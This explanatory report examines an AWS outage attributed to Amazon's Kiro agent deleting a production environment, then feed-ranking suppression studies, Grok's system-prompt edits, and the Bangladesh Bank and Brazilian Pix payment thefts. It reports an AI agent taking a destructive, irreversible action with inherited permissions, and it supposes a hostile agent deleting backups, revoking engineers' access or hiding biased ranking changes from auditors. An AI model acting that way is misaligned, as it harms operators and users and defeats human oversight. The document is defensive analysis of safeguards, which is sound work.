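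The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was making changes and chose to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources agree that permissions were part of the problem. They said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro therefore had them too.

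Amazon is right that the excessive permissions mattered. If the engineer's account had lacked the right to delete the environment, AWS's systems would have refused Kiro's command. But the deletion also depended on Kiro's choice, since an engineer with the same access might have restarted a server or corrected one setting instead. Amazon's statement addresses only the permissions.

Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on what engineers with the same access would have done about the same fault. Kiro's choice was a large part of the cause if almost none of them would have deleted the environment, but it mattered little if most would have. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison, and a single incident can't settle the question. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer because, as GeekWire points out,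 it sells such agents to its cloud customers. The anonymous employees may have had motives of their own, such as resentment at having to use the tools.

It is also unclear how the deletion got past the usual approvals. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, and Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes ordinarily need approval from two people. The engineer's permissions were broad enough to make the change without a second person, and Kiro inherited them. Amazon said that Kiro also asks for authorisation before every action by default, though users can configure which actions it may take. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which makes a changed default somewhat more likely. If the engineer did approve the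 deletion, the prompt did not make clear what the agent was about to do.

AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use, and gave staff further training. These measures seem fairly consistent with the claim of user error, although The Decoder thinks they fit it poorly. A company whose engineer had too much access would add a second reviewer whether or not an AI had been involved. The measures do suggest that AWS considered the old arrangement unsafe in general, and that the engineer was not the only one at fault.

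Outsiders have little evidence about the December interruption beyond press coverage and Amazon's reply. AWS promises a public report only after events with broad and significant effects on customers. It published one for October but kept its account of the December interruption internal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) classifies the AI as the main cause, but software made that classification, and the entry draws on the same press coverage and reply.

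The December outage was far smaller than October's by every measure except duration. Amazon called it brief in its statement without giving a length, but if the reported 13 hours is right, it lasted 90 per cent as long as October's. Few people need to see their cloud bill on a particular day, and hardly any other service depends on Cost Explorer, whereas AWS needed DynamoDB to start servers, run customers' programs and let people log in. A deletion's effects depend much more on what relies on the deleted thing than on whether a person, a fixed program or an AI deleted it.

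Ordinary faults also account for most of the large cloud outages since then. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), which includes Microsoft's global outage in November, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems.

### A second incident and the review of March 2026

The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. The senior employee described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of Amazon. Nobody has published enough detail to show what Q Developer did.

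More evidence came from Amazon's retail website, which had four severe incidents within a week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that a document prepared for a review meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or they may have decided it was wrong.

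Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's error do more damage than it should have. This argument is harder to accept than the one about Kiro. The old wiki page might also have misled someone who read it directly, but that person would have had a chance to notice its age.

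A disruption on 2 March did much more damage than the Kiro incident. Customers saw wrong delivery times, and there were about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to NDTV, which relays Business Insider's account of internal documents. According to the documents, Q was partly to blame. This may well be the incident with the outdated wiki. If so, the AI did more harm by giving advice than Kiro did with permission to delete things, and the incident would be a real example of the harm through bad advice that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

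The larger loss, of 6.3 million orders, was more than 50 times the smaller one and had no reported connection with AI. It came from an outage on 5 March, after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. NDTV describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

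The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools, and says that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. The two-reviewer rule could be compatible with that denial if it applied to every change to the 335 systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

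Either rule works only if reviewers have time to read the changes. If AI tools let engineers submit twice as many changes, and each needs two reviewers instead of one, the company needs four times as much reviewing. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October and January, many of them middle managers, and was reportedly aiming for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A reviewer with too many changes to read may approve them after a glance, and the company would still record two approvals for each change.

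### Least privilege, approval and rollback

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its current task requires. An agent repairing Cost Explorer might need to read error logs, change certain settings and restart servers. If it also needed to delete something, it could request that permission separately. An experienced engineer may need wider permissions for emergencies, but an agent that inherits the engineer's account has them during routine work too. Giving the agent its own account avoids this and identifies its actions in the logs.

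Least privilege is hard to apply to repairs because nobody knows exactly what a repair will require until someone has found the fault. An agent with very narrow permissions will often stop and ask for more, and a busy engineer will be tempted to grant everything at once. Least privilege would also have done little in October, because the clean-up program's job was to delete old plans. A more specific rule, that no program may delete the plan in force, would have kept the address record from going empty.

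An approval rule requires a person to agree to a change before it takes effect. It works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending a payment that settles at once. If an agent asks before every small step, people soon click "yes" without reading. Deleting Cost Explorer's whole environment should have been rare enough for a second engineer to review it carefully, provided the request listed what would be deleted and which customers were using it. Kiro's default prompt is a weaker safeguard because the person approving the action is the one who gave the agent the task, and probably already believes the agent is on the right track.

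People could not have approved the October changes one by one, because the Enactors continuously updated a vast number of records. Only another program can check each change at that speed. It could, for example, reject any change that leaves an important address with no servers behind it. This check would work equally well on changes from an AI agent, however persuasively the agent explained them.

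Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that worked. It requires a copy of that state and a way to restore it that the fault has not broken. In October the clean-up deleted the active plan, and the resulting inconsistency stopped the Enactors from applying another, so the automation could not repair the fault. After engineers restored the record by hand, EC2 took several more hours to recover, because restoring one service does not clear the backlog in the services that depend on it.

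In December, the order of the agent's two steps may have mattered most. If the agent had created and tested the new environment and moved customers to it before deleting the old one, the operator could have returned to the old one at any point before the deletion. This temporarily costs more because both environments have to run at once, and it is harder if the old one contains data that keeps changing. An operator could still make it a fixed rule for agents at little expense. For data that exists in only one place, the operator can delay deletion for a few days after the command so that an engineer can cancel it.

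If Kiro had been given the same freedom over DynamoDB's address records, a mistaken deletion could have caused an outage on October's scale, though no published account suggests that AWS gave it such access. AWS's engineers could probably have rebuilt the records after a mistake, as they did in October. But a hostile agent could first delete the backups or revoke the engineers' access, if its account allowed that. Backups and emergency logins should therefore be kept under accounts that neither the agent nor the engineer directing it can use alone.

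## Suppressing or promoting content through feeds and AI answers

A social media platform can hide an article by ranking it lower, without deleting it. Machine-learning models already rank content on large platforms, so interference does not require a break-in. Operators of AI assistants that answer questions about the news have a similar power.

### How a lower score hides a post

A platform has far more posts than any user will read. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or stop to read it. The software combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It can also multiply some scores by a penalty or a bonus, for example to push down spam.

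In an invented example, a feed scores posts from 0 to 1 and shows a user only those that score at least 0.60. A post about a factory accident scores 0.80. Someone then adds a rule that cuts the score of every post about the accident by 30 per cent. This post drops to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the feed doesn't show it to the user. The post is still on its author's page, and anyone with the link can open it, so a search for deleted posts would not find it.

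The rule hides posts that scored between 0.60 and about 0.86, since 0.60 ÷ 0.70 is 0.857. More popular posts about the accident still get through. A user who suspected censorship might see one of them and conclude she was wrong.

Real feeds often have no fixed cut-off, so what a user sees depends on how far she scrolls. If she reads 100 posts, the score of the hundredth is in effect the cut-off. Someone could therefore hide the accident post without changing its score, by giving bonuses to enough other posts to fill the first 100 places, and an investigator who looked only for penalties would miss this.

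A penalty's effect can also outlast the rule that imposed it, because a post that few people see gets few likes, and the model may treat the low count as evidence that the post is uninteresting.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that deliberately reordered people's feeds. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server, which returned it in a new order. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with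 at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

The extension changed nothing for three days, then altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for seven days in two separate experiments. In the first, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in their original order.

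Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). After a week with fewer hostile posts, they were 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). With more hostile posts, they were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Given these intervals, the true effects could be anywhere from very small to almost twice the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final version published in *Science* in November 2025, gives both effects as about two points.

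The experiment also shows how well demotion hides posts. Participants in the first experiment saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than the control group did, though anyone who scrolled far enough would still have reached them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing from the feeds, partly because of concerns about censorship.

Few participants could tell that their feeds had been reordered. About 74 per cent said the extension had not affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Time on the site, likes and shares did not change by a statistically significant amount, so a company that monitored only those figures would probably not have noticed the reordering.

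The second experiment inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure to such posts by only 23 per cent, yet it had about as large an effect as hiding nearly all of them. Adding posts may therefore be an easier way to change people's feelings than hiding posts. The evidence for this is weak, because the intervals around both estimates are wide and the inserted posts were not typical of what participants would otherwise have seen.

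The experiment did not require X's cooperation. According to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, real-world tests of a platform's features generally need the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. The new method lets researchers work without it, but a malicious browser extension could use the same method to reorder the feed of anyone who installed it. TLS would not prevent this, because an extension works inside the browser, after the page has been decrypted.

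### X's own algorithm

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking that X itself was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The experiment lasted about seven weeks. Before it began, 76 per cent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

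Switching the algorithm on moved participants' opinions in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the policy and news questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither change affected party loyalty or feelings towards the parties.

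Several hundred participants also let the researchers record the first 100 posts in both versions of their feed. News organisations accounted for about 27 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed but only 11 in the algorithmic one, while posts by political activists rose from about 22 to 27 per 100. The algorithm therefore hid more than half of the news posts from people who had chosen to follow those outlets.

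This does not show that anyone at X meant to suppress news. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the feed may have shown less news simply because news attracts fewer likes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. A ranking system that promotes popular posts can bury most of the news as a side effect, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from a deliberate penalty.

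The algorithm's influence also lasted after people stopped using it. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they viewed their feeds in chronological order, they would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This may explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to new content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

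If the first explanation is right, rollback works less well for a feed than for a cloud service. Engineers could restore the old ranking in minutes, but users would keep following the accounts they had found through the altered ranking.

### The 2020 election studies

Earlier experiments had suggested that feeds had little political influence. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. During the 2020 US election, they replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for three months, in experiments with more than 20,000 users on each platform.

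According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on them than the usual-feed group.

Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut the uncivil content people saw by almost half and increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

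Two related experiments also left attitudes unchanged. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The other hid reshared posts, which removed much of the political news from participants' feeds. Those participants ended up knowing less about the news, although the effect was not significant once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's users more generally. This tentative finding may matter more for suppression than the findings on attitudes, since people who suppress a story usually want to keep others from learning about it.

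### Why the results differ

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced incivility, which might be expected to calm people, but it also showed them more political content and more unreliable sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, so no other change offset the effect.

The 2020 studies also only switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect when they did the same on X, so the two sets of results agree where they overlap. The Facebook participants had already used the algorithmic feed for years, so it is risky to infer from the Facebook result that algorithms have no influence. On X, the accounts people followed seem to have preserved the algorithm's influence, but nobody has shown that this happened on Facebook.

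The experiments also measured different outcomes. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. This fits the X study well but Piccardi's less well, since feelings towards the other party shifted within a week there, perhaps because the reranking targeted them directly.

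Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment in late 2020, and these reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse on misinformation than it would have at another time. Meta had a large say in the research as well. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

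These experiments all changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's the same. If a platform hid a story from all its users, a user's friends could not mention it to her either, journalists would not see it spreading, and politicians would feel less pressure to respond, so the effect could be much larger than any of these trials measured. It could also be smaller than it first appears, because people may forget, and Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended.

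None of these trials hid a particular fact from participants, so they provide little evidence about whether a platform could keep a scandal or a safety warning from the public. Hiding something permanently would be difficult because people also learn from television, friends and other websites, but a delay may be enough. A false rumour about a bank can do harm after only a few hours at the top of people's feeds.

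### AI assistants as news distributors

An assistant usually gives one answer with a handful of sources. Users can scroll down a feed to find a demoted post, but they can't find an omitted source anywhere in an assistant's answer. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025, and looking for information was the most common use.

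AI assistants get a lot of news wrong even without interference. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, often because the answer credited a claim to a source that did not support it, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The answers date from mid-2025, so newer models may do better. The journalists' employers also compete with assistants for audiences, although the journalists judged all the answers by shared criteria.

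Ordinary mistakes are so common that a deliberate distortion is hard to spot. Suppose 20 per cent of an assistant's answers about an election have major errors, and someone alters the assistant so that the figure rises to 25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need to check about 1,100 answers from before the change and as many from after it. Few newspapers could do this for every subject they cover. An auditor who looked for errors that all favoured one candidate would need fewer answers, but would have to know in advance to look for that bias.

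### Grok's instructions, 2025

Grok, an assistant made by Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on X. Like other assistants, it receives a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. One edit to this prompt affects every user at once, much as one rule in a CDN's control plane reaches every server.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process early that morning and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

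Ball and Hackemann interpret the episode differently, as part of a deliberate effort to make Grok promote Musk's political views. Their suspicion is understandable, since Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, but the press reports they rely on do not establish who changed the prompt. For users the difference was small, because a single person could alter what a widely used assistant said about a political subject, and the check that should have prevented it did not work. AWS had the same weakness in December, when its agent made a change that no second person had reviewed.

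People noticed quickly because the subject kept appearing in unrelated answers. The instruction would have been less conspicuous if it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, or if it had told the assistant to leave something out. In February 2025, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Users could find the instruction only because Grok would show them its prompt, which many assistants are instructed not to do.

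Prompts are also a clumsy way to change a model's opinions. In July 2025, after xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", some of its answers praised Hitler. A prompt meant to tilt answers on one subject may cause strange behaviour on others and attract attention. Training the model on carefully chosen examples would probably be less noticeable, but it takes more skill, time and computing power.

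### Safety methods that can serve censorship

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they intend, for example by refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods can make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They describe three points at which a government or a company could intervene:

- Before training, it can filter the text from which the model learns. This costs the most, since someone must train the model again from scratch, but the model then lacks the information altogether.
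- After the initial training, it can reward the answers it prefers. The effect lasts, although determined users can sometimes get around it.
- While the model is in use, it can edit the system prompt or add a filter that blocks certain answers. This is cheap and immediate, and just as easy to reverse.

Chinese companies use all three, according to reports. China's internet regulator reportedly has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of those concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had detected it.

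A government can also influence models it does not control. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship had shaped much of the text available in that language. One of their remedies is to keep many competing models available so that users can compare them, but models trained on the same censored text may all leave out the same facts. Users might learn more by comparing answers in several languages than by comparing models from different companies.

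The paper shows that alignment methods can serve censorship and that some organisations use them that way. It does not measure how often this happens outside China or how much it changes what users believe, and its examples come from other people's studies and from journalism. It also defines misuse broadly, to include any use that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision, which might cover many ordinary commercial choices.

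Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that a government does not need alignment methods because it can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. But people notice a ban, and they have less reason to look for another model if an altered one still helps with homework and recipes. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that laws and courts limit such abuse in democracies, though American law might protect a company that chose to slant its own model. They do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can do serious harm. Alignment methods would also help a developer make an assistant that resists a malicious instruction from a rogue employee.

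### What auditors can find under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit every year, explain the main criteria they use to rank content, and offer at least one feed that is not based on a profile of the user. Regulators can order a company to explain how its algorithms work, and approved researchers can request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

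Auditors with these powers can detect a large and lasting bias. Gauthier and colleagues needed only a browser extension and the two feeds that X offered to find that X's algorithm hid more than half of news posts. An auditor inside the company could also read the ranking rules, check who had changed them, and calculate what a post would have scored without a penalty. In the example of the factory accident, a rule that names the subject would be easy to find.

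A short or narrow intervention is much harder to catch. If an auditor tests the live feed on 20 days spread over a year, the chance of testing on the one day that someone suppresses a story is about 5 per cent. After that, the auditor could discover the suppression only from the company's own records, and only if they are complete and the auditor thinks to look. An outsider who tests with invented accounts will also miss a penalty that applies only to certain real users.

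The Act requires a platform to tell users when it demotes their posts for breaking the law or the platform's rules, and to give a reason. This duty does not apply when a post merely gets a low score. Someone who wanted to hide posts about the accident could therefore adjust the model to predict less interest in industrial accidents, without citing a rule. The users would receive no notice, and an auditor who inspected the model would find millions of numbers with no labels showing which ones relate to accidents. The auditor could still compare the model's predictions with how people responded when they did see such posts, but this would not show whether the error was deliberate.

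Assistants are even harder to audit from outside, because the same question can produce different answers and there is often no neutral version to compare them with. Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, helps only if the company uses the published text. The Act was also written with platforms and search engines in mind, before most people had used a chatbot.

We can only guess how an AI agent would behave if a platform let it maintain the ranking system. It would make many small changes, and a harmful one might look like the rest. A platform could guard against this by keeping a random 1 per cent of users on a version of the ranking that the agent cannot alter. If posts about an accident reached 2 per cent of those users but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else, engineers would know that something had changed. But they would have to think to compare posts on that subject, and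 a penalty aimed at a few hundred people would not show up in the averages. A log of every ranking change, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would at least let someone investigate once a user complained.

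## Forged payment orders at Bangladesh Bank and in Brazil

SWIFT confirms only which bank's system sent a payment order, so someone who can send orders from that system can get other banks to pay out the bank's money without breaking into them. In February 2016, thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank this way. In June 2025, other thieves probably took more from several Brazilian institutions through one supplier that connected those institutions to Pix, the country's instant payment system. AI had no reported part in either theft.

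### The orders sent to New York, February 2016

Bangladesh Bank keeps most of its foreign reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in an account that averages about $1 billion. To pay someone abroad, it sends the New York Fed an order over SWIFT. The New York Fed deducts the amount and sends it through Fedwire, the American settlement system for large payments, to a correspondent bank, where the payee's own bank has an account.

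On Thursday 4 February 2016, forged orders for about $951 million left Bangladesh Bank's system. According to an FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the orders looked authentic. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid out $101 million, of which $81 million went to the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka. American investigators blame North Korean hackers.

Accounts differ slightly on the number of orders. Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, reports that officials told Reuters the New York Fed rejected 35 orders and then received all 35 again. Bangladesh Bank (2019), in its lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received the money, counts 36 orders in the first round, one of them complete, and 34 in the second, because the thieves forgot to resend one. That total of 70 matches the opinion by the American judge Schofield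 (2020), in *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation*. In both versions, the New York Fed paid five orders and held 30.

### Which checks failed and which worked

SWIFT's authentication worked as designed, which was no help, because the orders really did come from Bangladesh Bank's system.

The New York Fed then checked the orders' format, a step meant to catch clerical errors, and rejected 35 because they did not name a correspondent bank. The thieves added the names and finished resending the orders by 2 p.m. New York time.

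Five orders went through automatically, although they looked nothing like the bank's usual business. Das and Spicer report in a Reuters investigation that Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, or about 36 a month, and that none had paid an individual. It now appeared to be sending a month's worth in four hours, mostly to individuals. A simple rule that held orders far outside a customer's habits would probably have stopped them all. The New York Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time and usually looked for odd payments the next day. Its general counsel told a member of Congress that its procedures "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer", according to *Bangladesh reserve heist*. The Fed considered that protection the job of SWIFT and the customers.

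The sanctions screen did much better, by luck. The Philippine branch's address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The New York Fed says it blocked 30 of the resubmitted orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. Those 30 were worth $850 million, according to a Bangladesh Bank document described in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*.

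The match doesn't fully explain the blocks, because four of the orders that New York paid also contained the word "Jupiter". The New York Fed has not publicly explained why those four went through. The Bangladesh Bank document instead attributes the 30 blocks to a lack of details about the payees.

The fifth payment, of $20 million, was for a "Shalika Fundation" in Sri Lanka. Staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation noticed the misspelling of "Foundation". They also thought the amount was unusually large, so they might have stopped the payment even without the misspelling. The bank returned the money.

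The other four payments went to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. According to the lawsuit, someone had opened the accounts in May 2015 under false names, with $500 in each, and left them unused for nearly nine months. An RCBC operations manager noticed the sudden deposits on Friday evening, and the bank placed a hold, but senior staff lifted it about 45 minutes later. Schofield repeats much of this account, but she had to accept the allegations as true when ruling on the motion, so they are not findings. RCBC has called the lawsuit baseless.

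### Weekends and time zones

Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, and New York's is Saturday and Sunday. In the Philippines, Monday 8 February was a holiday for the Chinese New Year. Tuesday was the first day after the thieves sent the orders when all three banks were open.

| Day | Dhaka | New York | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Closed for the evening | Pays five orders and queries twelve | Closed for the night |
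| Friday 5 | Weekend | Reviews the orders and sends more queries | Money arrives, and $22.7 million leaves the first accounts |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend, but staff discover the theft | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 | Sends stop requests over SWIFT | Warns the correspondent banks in the evening | Holiday |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Receives the stop requests, but $58.1 million more leaves the first accounts |

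The New York Fed's first query reached Bangladesh Bank over SWIFT at nearly 4 a.m. on Friday, but the thieves had disabled the printer on which staff normally read SWIFT messages. An official on duty that morning thought the printer had broken down, as it had before, and left the repair for the next day. Staff printed the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, almost 40 hours after the first forged order.

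They then sent three emails to an address they found on the New York Fed's website, followed by phone calls and a fax, but the Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. Bangladesh Bank got its SWIFT connection working again on Monday, when RCBC was closed.

RCBC received the stop requests at about 9:11 on Tuesday morning, according to Schofield's summary of the allegations. Its staff moved the $58.1 million between 10:24 and 11:37, and the bank did not freeze the original accounts until 3:31 that afternoon, when they were almost empty. More than two thirds of the stolen money was therefore still in four known accounts when the warning arrived.

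Some of the remedies were simple. Das and Spicer report that the New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders. The hotline matters because it doesn't depend on the system that an intruder may control. Within two weeks of the theft, the New York Fed had also agreed with Bangladesh Bank to authenticate payments in several stages, according to Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says*.

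Most of the money left the banking system through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. By early 2019, Bangladesh Bank had recovered only about $15 million, according to The Express Tribune. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of the full $81 million from RCBC, but Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit in New York was still open in March 2026, according to an order by Masley (2026) in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*.

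### C&M Software and Pix, June 2025

Pix moves money between accounts at Brazilian institutions within seconds, at any hour. Each institution settles its customers' payments from a balance at the central bank. Smaller institutions often reach the system through a technology supplier, and C&M Software connected almost 300 of them.

On Monday 30 June 2025, someone used C&M's systems to send Pix orders in its clients' names. Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025) reconstructs the theft from press and police accounts. BMP Money Plus, which provides banking services to other financial companies, had the largest known loss. Between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m., 166 transfers moved R$541 million (about $97 million) from its balance at the central bank to 29 companies and 79 people.

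Police arrested a C&M employee on suspicion of selling his access. C&M said that the criminals had misused clients' credentials and that its critical systems were intact, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). Apura thinks the thieves probably gained access to the keys that C&M held for signing its clients' orders. The central bank's system would then have received correctly signed orders from institutions with enough money to pay. That system did not check for fraud because it relied on the sending institution to do so. BMP's own checks could not have stopped the orders if they originated at C&M, its supplier.

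As in Sri Lanka, an employee of a receiving bank raised the alarm, calling a BMP executive at 4 a.m. about an incoming transfer of R$18 million. The executive checked the account and saw more unauthorised transfers. He contacted C&M an hour later, but BMP's team did not stop the transfers until about 7 a.m.

The total loss is uncertain. Three institutions told police they had lost a total of R$694 million, or about $125 million, while press estimates ranged from $72 million to more than $700 million. Reports also differ on whether there were six victims or eight. BMP said that its customers had lost nothing and that it had enough collateral to cover the theft.

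The central bank ordered C&M to disconnect its clients that same day. This stopped further thefts through the company but also interrupted Pix at institutions that had lost no money. A bank that cannot make payments may leave other banks short of funds. On 3 July the central bank let C&M resume Pix transfers, but only on weekdays from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., so that people would be at work to notice a problem. This restriction removed round-the-clock payment, one of the main attractions of an instant payment system.

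Two months later, thieves tried to steal about R$710 million in a similar way through another supplier, Sinqia. In September 2025 the central bank tightened its rules for these suppliers and capped each transfer by institutions that use them at R$15,000, unless they meet further security requirements. Under that cap, the theft from BMP would have required more than 36,000 transfers instead of 166. Thieves could still automate that many, but the volume would be much easier to notice.

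### Speed and the chance of getting money back

Pix was faster at every stage. The New York Fed paid the four Philippine orders within 36 minutes, but the money arrived the next day and some of it stayed in the first accounts until Tuesday. In Brazil the recipients could use the money almost immediately, and the thieves tried to turn it into cryptocurrency before the working day began.

Yet the Brazilian victims seem to have recovered money sooner. BMP said within four days that it had recovered about $29 million, 30 per cent of the loss it reported to the police. Bangladesh Bank had recovered less than a fifth of its loss after three years. The early figures for Brazil are rough, and two cases can't establish a general rule. A plausible explanation is that all the Brazilian institutions answered to one central bank, which suspended seven of them from Pix on suspicion of receiving stolen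 money, while Bangladesh Bank needed help from banks and courts in other countries.

Pix also has a procedure for returning money after fraud, which C&M said it had used to recover part of the loss. The original procedure could recover money only from the first account that received it, so thieves could defeat it by moving the money again. The central bank was working on a version that follows the money beyond that account, and it was on the agenda of Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) that October.

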